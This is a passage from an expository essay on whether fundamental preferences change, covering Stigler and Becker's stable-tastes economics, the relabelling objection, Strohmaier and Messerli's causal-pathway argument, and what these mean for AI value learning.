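# Whether fundamental preferences really change, and why it matters for learning human values

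## What it means for a preference to change

Preference change is a topic in economics, philosophy and decision theory, the formal study of how people choose and how they ought to. It concerns what happens when someone stops wanting what they used to want. Suppose a shopper who has bought the same brand of mustard for ten years switches to another. If she switched because she read that the old brand contains an ingredient she avoids, or because its price doubled, she may still want exactly what she always wanted from mustard and be responding to new facts. But if she grew tired of the flavour, without learning anything new about the mustard or seeing its price change, her taste itself seems to have changed.

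Scholars disagree about whether tastes themselves ever change and, if so, how often. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes can explain most apparent changes in taste, and some philosophers have since argued the opposite. The answer matters to anyone who tries to serve a person's wishes over time, now including designers of AI systems that learn what people want from their behavior.

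### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. This differs from the impersonal claim that one thing is better, and from a wish, which can be for one thing alone.

Utility represents preferences as numbers. If someone prefers X to Y, X gets the larger number, and if they are indifferent, both get the same number. This requires preferences that are complete (for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if they prefer X to Y and Y to Z, they also prefer X to Z). Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes that sense from the modern one, in which the numbers only record preferences the person already has.

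So far the numbers represent only the order of a person's preferences. Theorists use gambles to also measure how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. Suppose a person ranks the opera above the cinema and the cinema above staying at home. She can choose either the cinema for certain or a gamble that yields the opera or an evening at home. If she takes the gamble only when the chance of the opera is above 0.8, the number for the cinema lies eight tenths of the way from the number for home to the number for the opera. The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

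Expected utility extends this to choices with uncertain results. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability the person gives each one. In standard theory, people choose the option with the highest expected utility. In his 1954 version, the statistician Leonard Savage divided every decision into acts, states of the world outside the person's control, and consequences. The value of an act is calculated from the utilities of its consequences, which reflect the person's tastes, and the probabilities of the states, which reflect the person's beliefs.

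### Fundamental and derived preferences

Some preferences change because beliefs do. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change*, a short philosophical introduction from 2023, illustrates this with a stranger who holds a lottery ticket in each hand. Suppose a person assigns a utility of 100,000 to winning and 0 to losing, and gives each ticket a 0.00001 probability of winning. Each ticket then has an expected utility of 1, and she does not care which she gets. She then hears the winning number and recognises it as the one on the left-hand ticket. Allowing for a misread digit, she raises that ticket's probability of winning to 0.99999. Its expected utility rises to 99,999, so she now prefers it to the other ticket.

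The rule behind the jump is Bayesian updating. On learning that A is true, a person's new probability for B should equal the probability she previously gave to B on the supposition that A:

new P(B) = old P(B given A) = old P(A and B) ÷ old P(A)

Only the probabilities moved. Winning was worth 100,000 before the announcement and is worth 100,000 after it.

Her preference for the left-hand ticket is a *derived preference*: she holds it because of another preference, for winning over losing, together with a belief about which ticket wins. A *fundamental preference* is one that does not rest on any other preference the person has together with their beliefs. Wanting to win the lottery is probably not fundamental either, since most people want the money for what it buys. A rough way to find the fundamental ones is to keep asking why, until the person can reply only that they like this more than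 that. Strohmaier and Messerli's example is someone who likes the smell of old books more than an expensive perfume. Happy hours with a second-hand children's book may have caused the liking, but they are not a further preference from which it follows. (Some decision theorists doubt that the questioning ever has to end in a preference of this kind.)

"Rests on" can mean here that one mental state determines another, or that one preference justifies another. Strohmaier and Messerli assume that the two coincide in a mind that works well. They also point out that the content of a preference does not reveal its rank. One believer may want to obey God because she wants to do good and thinks God commands it, while another wants to do good because she wants to obey God. A preference can also be mixed, as when a citizen prefers democracy to authoritarian rule partly for its own sake and partly because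 she thinks it limits corruption.

A *fundamental preference change* is the gain, loss or reversal of at least one fundamental preference. The definition should not exclude changes that involve new information, because information can cause a fundamental change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of someone they love and afterwards has no appetite for company. The news causes the change without giving the person a reason, in light of what they already wanted, to think parties a poor means to their ends. A change is derived when the information produces it through the person's other preferences and beliefs.

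Most preference changes that come from changes in belief are unremarkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities, and who may drop the preference if she drops the belief. A belief can also affect how much someone wants a thing without affecting their chance of getting it. A prize trip to Florida loses its appeal when the forecast turns bad, although the weather doesn't affect who wins.

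The line between fundamental and derived preferences is easy to draw in Savage's scheme, which separates the utilities of consequences from everything else. It is harder to draw in Richard Jeffrey's rival decision theory, which gives a single kind of score, desirability, to every statement that might be true, whether it describes an act, an outcome or the weather. The philosopher Richard Bradley recovers the distinction by treating the desirabilities of possible worlds as fundamental, where each world is a complete specification of how things might be. The desirability of anything less specific can be calculated from these and the probabilities. The lottery announcement doesn't change the ranking of worlds, so it counts as a derived change. Strohmaier and Messerli instead look for fundamental preferences among people's actual mental states, and few people have a ranking of complete worlds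 in mind. The choice of definition can affect whether fundamental preferences are found to change, because constancy is easier to find when the theorist may describe the alternatives in as much detail as she likes.

### One decision, three causes

Strohmaier and Messerli also supply a case with convenient numbers, a student who is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying and getting in is worth 20 to her. Applying and getting turned down is worth −10, because of the wasted effort. Not applying is worth 0. She puts her chance of a place at 0.4, so the expected utility of applying is

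0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 8 − 6 = 2

and since 2 beats 0, she intends to apply. Then, before the deadline, she gives up the plan. Any one of three changes would be enough.

| What changed | Chance of a place | Value if accepted | Value if rejected | Expected utility of applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.4 | 20 | −10 | 2 |
| Information | 0.3 | 20 | −10 | −1 |
| Fundamental preference | 0.4 | 12 | −10 | −1.2 |
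| Circumstances | 0.4 | 15 | −15 | −3 |

She may have found admissions figures that led her to lower her estimate of her chances, and applying stops being worthwhile once she puts them below one in three. She may have come to care less about being a student, and applying stops being worthwhile once she values a place below 15. Or the university may have lengthened its forms, which lowers the value of applying by 5 whether or not she gets in, and any drop of more than 2 would have deterred her. In all three cases, an onlooker sees only that she doesn't apply.

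The fall from 20 to 12 reverses one of her preferences, even though she still ranks a place above not applying, and not applying above a rejection. The strength of a preference shows in choices between gambles with stated odds. Earlier she would have accepted a gamble that gave her a place with probability 0.4 and a rejection otherwise, but now she would decline it. A new estimate of her chances cannot explain this reversal, because the odds are part of the description of the gamble.

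The same numbers could have different causes, though. If she wanted a degree only for the salary, learning that graduates earn less than she had thought would also lower the value of a place to 12, and the cause would be information. If the forms stayed the same but she developed a distaste for writing about herself, the burden of applying would again rise by 5, this time because her preferences had changed. A chance of 0.3 could reflect a real cut in the number of places, which is a change in circumstances that she then hears about. The labels in the table therefore depend on assumptions about what she wanted for its own sake, what she believed and what her options really involved, none of which is visible in the decision.

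### Preference as a pattern of choices and as a state of mind

What would make one of these explanations true and the others false depends on what a preference is, and there are two main conceptions of preference.

On the behaviourist conception, a preference is a summary of choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee is, on this view, someone who takes tea when they could have either. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states from the theory, and the approach that followed is known as revealed preference theory. Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, which argues against the theory's recent revival among philosophers, describes its core as the view that "preferences are just patterns in choice-behavior". On the mentalist conception, a preference is a state of mind that, together with beliefs, causes choices.

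In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) criticize the especially strict behaviourism of the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who hold that the content of an economic theory consists entirely in what it implies about choices. On this view, two theories that imply the same choices are really one theory. So if "she cares less about a place" and "she thinks less of her chances" implied the same choices by the student in every situation, the two descriptions would have the same content.

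In fact, she would choose differently under the three explanations in some situations. For example, she might be offered a guaranteed place and asked how large a further sacrifice she would make to take it up. Based on the figures in the table, she would accept up to 20 if only her information had changed, 12 if her preference had changed, and 15 if the forms had grown longer. A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can therefore draw a good part of the distinction, though strict behaviourism rules out any difference that no choice would reveal.

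Dietrich and List reply that a theory's content regularly goes beyond the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and physicists accepted electrons because of the traces they leave. The available evidence isn't fixed either. Self-reports and physiological or neuroscientific measurements may help assess a hypothesis that choices alone can't settle. If that is right, two people can make identical choices for different reasons, and which reasons they have is a factual question.

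Another argument for mentalism is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If a woman takes the bus because she wrongly thinks the trains are on strike, her choice does not show that she prefers buses, and nobody could infer her preference from it without knowing what she believed. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts the point about belief but denies that it defeats the behavioural reading. Beliefs can be included in the description of the options, so that the woman chose from a set without a train in it, and her preference is still a pattern in what she chooses from such sets. This may well be all an economist needs to study bus fares, and it also allows a change in information to be distinguished from a change in preference.

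A behavioural conception of preference does less to capture the distinction between fundamental and derived preferences, which depends on how a person's attitudes rest on one another. The nearest behavioural substitute would be to ask which choices vary with which beliefs, but this can miss a dependence. A citizen who values democracy both for its own sake and as a check on corruption would still choose it if she lost her belief about corruption, yet her preference now rests partly on that belief. On the mentalist conception, which Strohmaier and Messerli adopt throughout, this dependence is a fact about her, and so is whether a given change reached her fundamental preferences. Functionalism, a position in between, identifies a preference by its causal role in producing behaviour and counts it as real if the best theories of that behaviour need it. The question of whether fundamental preferences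 changed arguably keeps most of its content under functionalism too, since a lowered hope of admission and a lowered desire for it play different causal roles.

### Value learning

Value learning means inferring a person's preferences from choices, ratings or words so that a system can act on them. The usual method represents what the person wants as a *reward function*, a rule that gives every outcome a numerical score. The designers assume that people tend to pick the option with the higher score, and do so more reliably when the gap is wider. A computer then searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Ratings are used in a similar way. People compare two answers from a chatbot and say which is better, an algorithm fits scores to their judgments, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. But choices also depend on what the person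 believed and how much effort or money each option took. Suppose a digital assistant helped the student with her applications last year and sees her send none this year. If her information changed, the assistant could help by checking whether the admissions figures are right. If the forms grew longer, it could help with the forms. If she no longer wants to be a student, both would be a nuisance, and the assistant should drop the subject. Its designers cannot stay neutral about which of these happened, because even the simplest procedure depends on an assumption about this. Fitting one reward function to both years' choices assumes that what she wants has stayed the same. Fitting a new one to this year's choices alone, while treating her beliefs and the effort and money required as unchanged, attributes the whole difference to a change in what she wants.

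## Stigler and Becker's case for stable tastes

When a person's behavior changes, an analyst can assume that the person's wants stayed the same and look for another cause. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, urged all economists to do this. The title is an old Latin maxim meaning that there is no disputing about tastes. Most people take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste, but Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as a statement of fact. On their reading, people don't argue over tastes for the same reason they don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which is that both "will be there next year, too" and are the same for everyone.

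Before Stigler and Becker, economists had mostly taken people's wants as given without claiming that wants never change. Milton Friedman, quoted in Jacobs's *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (2016), called this a division of labor in which economists trace the consequences of what people want and leave it to psychologists to study how they came to want it. Stigler and Becker thought this arrangement let economists give up too early, because they could attribute a change in behavior to a change in tastes and pass the problem to whoever studies tastes. If economists assume that tastes are stable, they have to keep searching for a change in prices or incomes.

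Explanations based on prices and incomes have the advantage that they can be tested and found false. Suppose butter sales fall. Anyone can check whether the price rose, and if it did, sales should recover when the price comes back down. The claim that people came to like butter less has no such testable consequence, and if sales had risen, an economist could have said that people came to like it more. Jacobs reports that Becker and Robert Michael argued in 1973 that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form, so a model in which preferences could change would explain any observation.

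Stigler and Becker granted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly, since it is a claim about the world, and asked readers to judge it by its results. They limited it to "widespread and/or persistent" behavior and listed facts that it did not yet explain, such as inflation and the rarity of polygynous societies. In places they claimed only that economists may "usefully treat tastes as stable". This is much weaker than their comparison of tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which implies that tastes really are stable and the same for everyone. A doctor may do well to look first for treatable causes, even though some patients have an untreatable one. Similarly, the search for hidden prices could be useful to economists even if many people's fundamental preferences do change.

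### Commodities and shadow prices

In the usual theory of the consumer, utility depends on the goods a household buys. Stigler and Becker made it depend instead on *commodities*, the things people ultimately want, which households produce for themselves:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

For example, a household can't buy warmth directly, but it can produce it from fuel and insulation. The *shadow price* of warmth is what one more unit costs to produce. If an extra degree takes $3 of fuel a day, and new insulation cuts this to $1.50, the shadow price has halved even though the price of fuel hasn't changed. The household will probably keep the house warmer, and may buy either more fuel or less. In both cases, we wouldn't say its taste for warmth had changed.

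Shadow prices also include the value of time. A home-cooked meal that takes an hour costs more to someone who could have earned $50 in that hour than to someone who could have earned $15. Shadow prices depend on skill too, including what Stigler and Becker called *consumption capital*, a stock that past consumption builds up or runs down and that changes how much of a commodity a person gets from a given input.

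This model holds preferences among commodities fixed, so they serve as its fundamental preferences. Preferences among market goods are derived preferences, which depend on preferences among commodities and on beliefs about what each good will yield. These derived preferences can change any number of times without counting against the theory.

### Music and heroin

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker proposed that the taste stays constant and the listener gets better at listening. In their account, the listener produces a commodity called "music appreciation" from time and a stock of musical capital, which grows with past listening and education. As the stock grows, each unit of appreciation takes less time to produce. The listener then consumes more of it, for the same reason that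 people buy more of a good when its price falls.

Listening now also adds to the stock for later years, and this future benefit counts against today's cost:

shadow price of appreciation = (wage ÷ appreciation from one more hour) − A

Here A is the value of the time that today's appreciation will save in future. It shrinks towards zero as the remaining years run out. From this, Stigler and Becker inferred that young people have a reason to listen besides immediate pleasure, and that a musical habit may grow more markedly in youth than in old age. If education makes practice more productive, that would also explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, which Stigler and Becker defined as "music that educated people like".

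For heroin, A has the opposite sign. The commodity is euphoria, and each experience of it reduces the stock of "euphoric capital", so a later dose produces less euphoria. Stigler and Becker called such an addiction harmful and the musical kind beneficial, but they were describing only the effect on the stock, not whether the addiction hurts other people or is unwise.

Why would anyone take more of a drug that is working less well? The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which people cut their consumption of something when its price rises by 1%. A simplified version of the model shows how. It leaves out foresight, by setting A to zero, so that the user responds only to what a dose yields today. Let s be the euphoria from one unit of heroin and p the price of that unit, so that a unit of euphoria costs p ÷ s. If the demand for euphoria has a constant elasticity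 e, then for some constant k

euphoria = k × (p ÷ s)^(−e)

heroin = euphoria ÷ s = k × p^(−e) × s^(e − 1)

Heroin use is therefore proportional to s^(e − 1). Suppose tolerance halves s, and e is 0.5. Each unit of euphoria now takes twice as much heroin, so it costs twice as much, and the user cuts back on euphoria by 29%. Heroin use still rises by 41%, because 0.707 × 2 is 1.41. The same formula applies to music, with hours of listening in place of heroin.

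| Change in what one unit of input yields | Elasticity of demand for the commodity | Change in the commodity (euphoria, appreciation) | Change in the input (heroin, hours of listening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.5 | −29% | +41% |
| Halved | 2 | −75% | −50% |
| Doubled | 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| Doubled | 2 | +300% | +100% |

Someone whose musical skill doubles will therefore spend twice as long listening if e is 2. If e is 0.5, they will spend less time listening but still get more out of it.

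Stigler and Becker argued that heroin use grows with exposure because demand was inelastic to begin with, whereas most people suppose that addicts respond little to price because they are addicted. They also concluded that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would mostly take money from its users, while a tax on a beneficially addictive one would mostly reduce consumption. In the simplified model, a 10% rise in the price of the input cuts its use by just under 5% when e is 0.5 and by 17% when e is 2.

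Once the model includes foresight again, a person who sees how heroin will affect their later euphoria takes less of it when young, and perhaps none at all. A person who foresees this accurately and takes it anyway would be worse off, by their own preferences, if somebody stopped them. Becker and Kevin Murphy later developed this part into a full theory of rational addiction.

### Habit and custom

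John Stuart Mill had written that rulers follow the maxims of their predecessors and the habits of thought of their class, sometimes against their own interests. Stigler and Becker replied that habits save effort. Collecting the information for a new decision and thinking it through takes time, so a person who keeps doing what worked last time may be acting sensibly.

They worked this out for a shopper who buys one unit of something in each period. She can search for the lowest price every time, or search now and then and go back to the same seller in between, in which case the price she pays gradually creeps above the best one available. If a search costs C, the good costs p just after a search, and the price she pays rises by a proportion d with each purchase, the number of purchases she should make between searches is approximately

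r = √(2C ÷ (d × p))

Suppose a search costs $5 of her time, the good costs $10 and the price rises by 1% with each purchase. Then r is the square root of 100, so she should search once every ten purchases. This costs her about $10.95 a purchase including the searches, compared with $15 if she searched every time. If a price-comparison website cut the cost of a search to $1.25, she should search every fifth time. She would still want a low price for little trouble, as she always has, though an observer might think she had become less loyal to her usual shop.

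The same reasoning applies to skills and knowledge that suit a particular way of life, which are seldom worth abandoning for a temporary change. When a change is permanent, as with economic development, younger people usually adapt more than older ones. Stigler and Becker's explanation was that the young have more years left to benefit from adapting, whereas observers tend to conclude that the young are more easily drawn to novelty. Retraining that costs $20,000 and adds $2,000 a year to a person's income is a good investment at 25 and a poor one at 60, even if the two people want the same things.

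This account fits shopping better than it fits Mill's rulers. Economists can estimate the costs of searching and retraining, and the theory implies that people will drop a custom once the alternatives are familiar, cheap and clearly better by their own standards. Someone who keeps a demanding religious fast under those conditions is not doing so to save the cost of making a decision. Stigler and Becker could say that the fast produces some further commodity, such as standing in the congregation or peace of mind, but then the cost of deciding no longer helps explain why the person fasts.

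### Advertising

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith held that the central function of advertising is to create desires that did not exist before. Stigler and Becker thought this neither necessary nor useful as an explanation. They supposed that what a consumer gets from a product depends on what she knows about it, "whether real or fancied", and that advertising supplies some of this knowledge. In the simplest case,

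commodity = g × quantity of the product

where g rises with advertising. The shadow price of the commodity is then the product's price divided by g. Imagine that social prestige costs $10 a unit, whichever way people acquire it, and that buyers expect a certain ring to give them 20 units. They will pay up to $200 for it. If a campaign persuades them that the ring is worth 30 units of prestige, they will pay up to $300. The demand for the ring has shifted, but the demand for prestige has stayed where it was.

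Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising leads a household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more of the commodity from each unit of the product. They also doubted that anyone can sort advertisements into informative and persuasive ones by their content, since a plain and accurate offer to sell genuine dollar bills for ten cents each would be highly persuasive.

From this they predicted that firms can gain from advertising even in perfectly competitive markets. In textbook theory, such firms have no reason to advertise, because their customers already know that the products are alike. The maker of the ring competes with sellers of furs, large cars and elaborate parties, all of which produce prestige, but it still gains from advertising because it can charge more for a ring that seems to yield more prestige. Its incentive may even be greater in more competitive markets.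 If it were the only seller of prestige, supplying more would lower the price of a unit and reduce the gain, but with many rivals the price hardly moves. Stigler and Becker noted that this assumes firms in competitive markets can make their products stand out as easily as other firms can.

### Fashion

Fads seem especially hard to explain with stable tastes, and Stigler and Becker called their own remarks on them tentative. They proposed that the commodity people seek through fads is social distinction, which people earn by spotting early what others will come to approve. People can pursue novelty for its own sake without being confused about what they want, even if the pursuit seems circular.

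A person's distinction is the sum of two parts:

R = D + h

Here D depends on the people around her and h is what she contributes herself, for instance by dressing well or giving to approved charities. Suppose D is 80 and h is 20, so her distinction is 100. If a 10% rise in income makes her want 10% more distinction, she needs 110. D stays the same, so the extra 10 must come from her own efforts, and h rises by 50%, from 20 to 30. This would explain why fashion behaves like a luxury, with spending on it growing much faster than income.

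Distinction is also scarce, because one person's gain is largely someone else's loss. If her neighbors get richer too and buy better coats, her distinction falls, and she has to spend more on clothes to regain it. Stigler and Becker concluded that people in wealthy countries would pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes were identical. They also expected fashion to concentrate on things that other people see and that wear out fairly soon, such as dresses, and not on things like automobile pistons.

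### Information and circumstances

Only one of the four cases, advertising, is mainly about what people believe. The heroin user may have known everything about the drug from the start, but her body changes, and she needs more heroin to get the same euphoria. The listener acquires a skill, and the fashionable dresser faces richer neighbors. Habit involves information, but the shopper doesn't look for more of it because searching takes time and effort. Stigler and Becker hold fundamental preferences fixed and explain changes in behavior mostly by changes in circumstances.

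Decision theorists have often discussed a narrower thesis, that every change of preference comes from new information acting on stable fundamental preferences. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, by the philosopher Richard Bradley, is part of that discussion. One of Stigler and Becker's own examples is a counterexample to this narrower thesis. A heroin user comes to prefer a large dose to a small one because her tolerance has grown, though she has learned nothing new. Fads, by contrast, can be explained by information without assuming that anyone wants distinction. Jacobs describes models in which people copy one another because they treat other people's choices as evidence, so a little new information can start or stop a craze.

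Skill and information can be hard to tell apart. A listener who learns to follow the separate voices of a fugue has gained both knowledge of music and some ability to hear it. Stigler and Becker did not need to distinguish the two, because both make music easier to appreciate. Jacobs adds that people may gain experience without noticing, and then be unable to tell whether they changed their behavior because they learned something or because they came to want something else.

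### The relabelling objection

Several critics have complained that Stigler and Becker moved the change to another part of the model and renamed it. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 1989, in a passage that Jacobs quotes, that assuming listening to music changes the taste for it is not very different from assuming it changes how well music relaxes the listener. If it is arbitrary to assume that tastes change, it may be just as arbitrary to assume that what a household can produce changes.

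The heroin example shows how exact the correspondence can be. One utility function that gives an elasticity of 0.5 is

utility = money left for other things − K ÷ euphoria

where K is a fixed number. Since euphoria is s times heroin, an economist can write the same function without mentioning euphoria:

utility = money left for other things − (K ÷ s) ÷ heroin

When tolerance halves s, K ÷ s doubles. An economist whose model left out euphoria would say that the user now cares twice as much about heroin relative to everything else, and would predict the same purchases as Stigler and Becker at every price. This equivalence does not depend on the particular function. If people make a commodity from goods and a stock of capital, a fixed utility function for the commodity can be rewritten as a utility function for the goods that shifts whenever the stock changes.

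Others have made the point about the theory in general. Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, called Becker's theory a rearrangement of the conventional one because, as Becker admitted, economists can derive the conventional theory from it. According to Jacobs, Spinnewyn showed in 1981 that redefining prices and initial wealth makes the approach equivalent to a model of rational habit formation, in which past consumption directly affects how much a person enjoys present consumption and the person takes this into account. Pollak (2002), in *Gary Becker’s Contributions to Family and Household Economics*, concluded that for explaining behavior it is "mere semantics" whether economists attribute unobserved differences to tastes or to household technology.

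Stigler and Becker anticipated the objection. They wrote of their account of advertising that "more than a simple change in language is involved", because it had different implications from the usual one. They also derived the prediction that competitive firms would advertise. They made a similar claim about addiction. If someone's use of a good grows with exposure, demand for the commodity should be inelastic when the addiction is harmful and elastic when it is beneficial. Researchers could tell which kind of addiction they were looking at by estimating the elasticity from how people respond to changes in the price of the input.

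That last test is weaker than it looks because it assumes the theory is true when it sorts addictions into two kinds. As the heroin and music calculations show, growing use fits an elasticity below 1 if the yield of each unit is falling, and an elasticity above 1 if the yield is rising. An economist who is free to choose whether the yield rises or falls can therefore fit the theory to almost any estimate. Evidence could count against the theory only if somebody measured the yield separately. This is at least conceivable for heroin, since a laboratory can measure the dose needed to produce a given physical effect. If tolerance had grown, demand for euphoria was elastic and people still used more, then falling yield could not explain the increase, and a change in taste would be one of the remaining explanations.

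It is less clear what anyone would measure for music. Pollak observes that listening time is measurable, whereas "music appreciation" looks more like a utility, a number representing how much a person likes something. If appreciation just means enjoyment, then saying that practice makes an hour yield more appreciation means that the practised listener enjoys the hour more, which Marshall already thought. A researcher could test whether listeners had learned to pick out themes and harmonies, but that skill is different from enjoyment, since a person could acquire a well-trained ear and grow bored with the music.

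Pollak also objects that shadow prices, which are supposed to describe a person's opportunities and leave tastes aside, depend partly on how she likes to spend her time. Someone who likes cooking gets both a meal and an enjoyable hour from her time in the kitchen, and the enjoyment offsets part of the meal's cost. A home-cooked meal therefore has a lower shadow price for her than for an equally skilled neighbor who hates cooking. An economist who explained their different dinners by the difference in price would be explaining them by tastes without realizing it. The same could happen with one person over time. If she comes to enjoy cooking, the shadow price of her dinners falls, and an economist could mistake the change in her tastes for a mere change in price.

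The charge of relabelling is therefore stronger in some cases than in others. It is weakest where what changes can be measured separately, as with the cost of a search or the neighbors' spending on clothes. A rival could say that the woman's taste for good coats rises whenever her neighbors buy them and predict much the same purchases, but only by adopting Stigler and Becker's hypothesis about the cause. Their insistence that economists name a cause and the direction of its effect is probably the most valuable part of the paper, though it does not require stable tastes. Pollak himself has estimated models in which preferences change with past consumption. The charge is hard to answer where no separate measure exists. Jacobs reports Sobel's 2005 remark that the levels of human capital, the production functions and even the nature of the commodities "can be freely selected by the modeler".

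Becker's later work shows how loosely the labels apply. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) described past experiences and social influences as stocks of personal and social capital. Pollak counts this book and the theory of rational addiction as a rejection of stable preferences, while Jacobs describes that theory as an application of Stigler and Becker's formal approach. Given Spinnewyn's result, both descriptions can be right about the same equations. The account of advertising changed more substantially. According to a Chicago Booth article about the book, also titled *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker and Murphy now treated advertisements as complements to the goods they advertise, as butter is to bread.

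The choice of label does matter for judging whether people are better off, as Pollak also points out. Suppose the heroin user in the example spent $100 a week before she developed tolerance and spends $141 now. If her preferences have stayed the same and each dose yields half as much euphoria, a treatment that restored the old yield would be worth about $83 a week to her. She would save $41 on heroin and regain euphoria she values at another $41 or so. If she has instead come to care twice as much about heroin, a treatment that undid the change would alter what she wants, and we can't calculate the value of that from these figures. On the strict behaviorism that Dietrich and List criticize, the two descriptions have the same content. On the mentalist conception, they differ over whether she gets less of what she always wanted or wants heroin more than she used to, and her own reports or physiological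 measurements might show which is true.

### The claim that everyone has the same tastes

Stigler and Becker also claimed that tastes do not differ importantly between people. They wrote that assuming different tastes had never helped explain any significant behavior and had served as "a convenient crutch" when an analysis got stuck. This claim is independent of their claim that tastes are stable over time. Two sisters could have different tastes in music that never change, and a whole population could come to like bitter food at the same age.

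Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, accepted most of the claim that preferences are stable but rejected the claim that they are uniform across people. Economists often say that differences in preference "explain everything and therefore nothing". Caplan replied that this is true only if no independent evidence limits what economists can say about preferences, and that personality psychologists have collected such evidence. He concluded from it that preferences are quite stable but "far from identical", and that they help to predict things economists care about.

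The evidence comes largely from questionnaires that score people on five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. According to the economist Eric Rasmusen's *Notes on Caplan (2003) on Personality Tests and the Five-Factor Model*, conscientiousness is the best predictor of job performance among the five, and criminals score low on conscientiousness and agreeableness. People who score high on neuroticism tend to crave food, drugs and other things that bring immediate benefits but long-term harm, so the trait is directly relevant to who becomes addicted. Both the scores and the ratings given by spouses and peers change little from the age of 30. In their twenties, however, people on average become more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic, open and extraverted. If the scores measure preferences, these changes count against the view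 that preferences never change.

It is uncertain whether personality tests measure preferences. Almlund, Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in a handbook chapter on personality traits, interpret measured personality as the product of preferences, constraints and information. A person might get a low score for conscientiousness because she cares little about finishing things, because she has never learned to plan, or because in her experience hard work goes unrewarded. The score reflects what she fundamentally wants only in the first case. Caplan's evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that people are interchangeable than against the idea that they share fundamental preferences.

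Stigler and Becker said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. If everyone has the same tastes, the explanation has to start from a difference in circumstances, such as a piano in the house or a body that gets unusual pleasure from alcohol. But an inherited capacity to get more euphoria from alcohol would lead to the same purchases as an inherited taste for it, so the relabelling objection also applies to differences between people.

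## The case for real change where its cause is known

Strohmaier and Messerli accept that an economist can explain heroin use, fashion and much else without supposing that anyone's fundamental preferences changed, but they deny that this settles whether those preferences did change. For some events, we know of a *causal pathway*, a physical or psychological process by which the event could alter a person's preferences. When that process is powerful enough, they think we have good reason to believe that some fundamental preference changed.

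### From a changed brain to a changed preference

Set out as numbered premises, with heroin as the example, their argument runs as follows:

1. The fact that someone can build a stable-preference model of a person's behavior does not show that the model is true.
2. A model in which fundamental preferences change can fit the same behavior, so we have to choose between the two on other grounds, including how plausible each is given what else we know.
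3. Preferences are mental states, and they exist in a person's nervous system.
4. Heroin interferes with the normal working of the nervous system, sometimes severely.
5. When the interference is severe, it would be surprising if it left every fundamental preference as it was.
6. So we have good reason to believe that heroin changes some users' fundamental preferences, unless someone can show why it would not.

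Bayesian updating explains why plausibility has to decide when two models fit equally well. For any two rival hypotheses,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence on one hypothesis ÷ its probability on the other)

If both models predict the same heroin purchases, the fraction is 1 and the purchases don't change the odds. Suppose someone thinks, because of what heroin does to the brain, that a change in fundamental preferences is three times as likely as constancy. She should still think so after seeing how much heroin people bought. She knows of no comparable process in a shopper who switches brands of washing powder, so she might start with odds of one to three that the shopper's fundamental preferences changed. If both models fit those purchases equally well, she should keep those odds.

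The claim that some preference would change is persuasive largely because it is weak. If a person has 100 fundamental preferences, and each has an independent 2% chance of changing during years of heroin use, the chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the preferences could only change all together, the chance would be 2%, so the result depends heavily on how independent they are. Because the claim is so weak, it also doesn't tell us which preference changed or in what direction. Someone could accept it and still think that Stigler and Becker were right about why heroin use grows, because the drug might have changed how much the user cares about her friends but not her desire for euphoria.

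Strohmaier and Messerli's other examples of events that affect the nervous system are brain damage, sleep deprivation, pregnancy and the physical maturation of children. Pregnancy and maturation are part of a healthy life, so a defender of stable tastes could not exclude them by limiting the theory to people in good health, as they might exclude brain damage and sleep deprivation. Maturation is a particular problem for Stigler and Becker. They limited their thesis to widespread or persistent behavior, which might excuse them from explaining what people do after a sleepless night, but growing up happens to everyone and has lasting effects.

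Strohmaier and Messerli concede in a footnote that formal models of preference change, including their own, may capture such cases less well than others. Many of these models start with a change in one or two preferences and work out how the person should adjust the rest to stay consistent. They explain little about how an injury or a growth spurt causes that initial change, so at present we can know what caused a change without having a worked-out theory of how it did so.

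### News that changes a person without giving a reason

New information can also be part of what causes a preference to change. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a letter that reports a death and ends someone's taste for company. The example is meant to show why information's role in such a change doesn't support the view that people only ever learn new facts about how to get what they already want.

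The story has two versions. In one, a woman went to parties mainly to see her brother, who was always there, and she learns from the letter that he has died. Her preference for parties rested on her preference for his company and her belief that he would be there. She lost the preference because she lost the belief, so the change is derived. In the other version, which is the one Strohmaier and Messerli have in mind, she liked company for its own sake and her brother lived abroad. The letter gives her no reason to expect duller parties or less friendly guests, but she still stops wanting to go.

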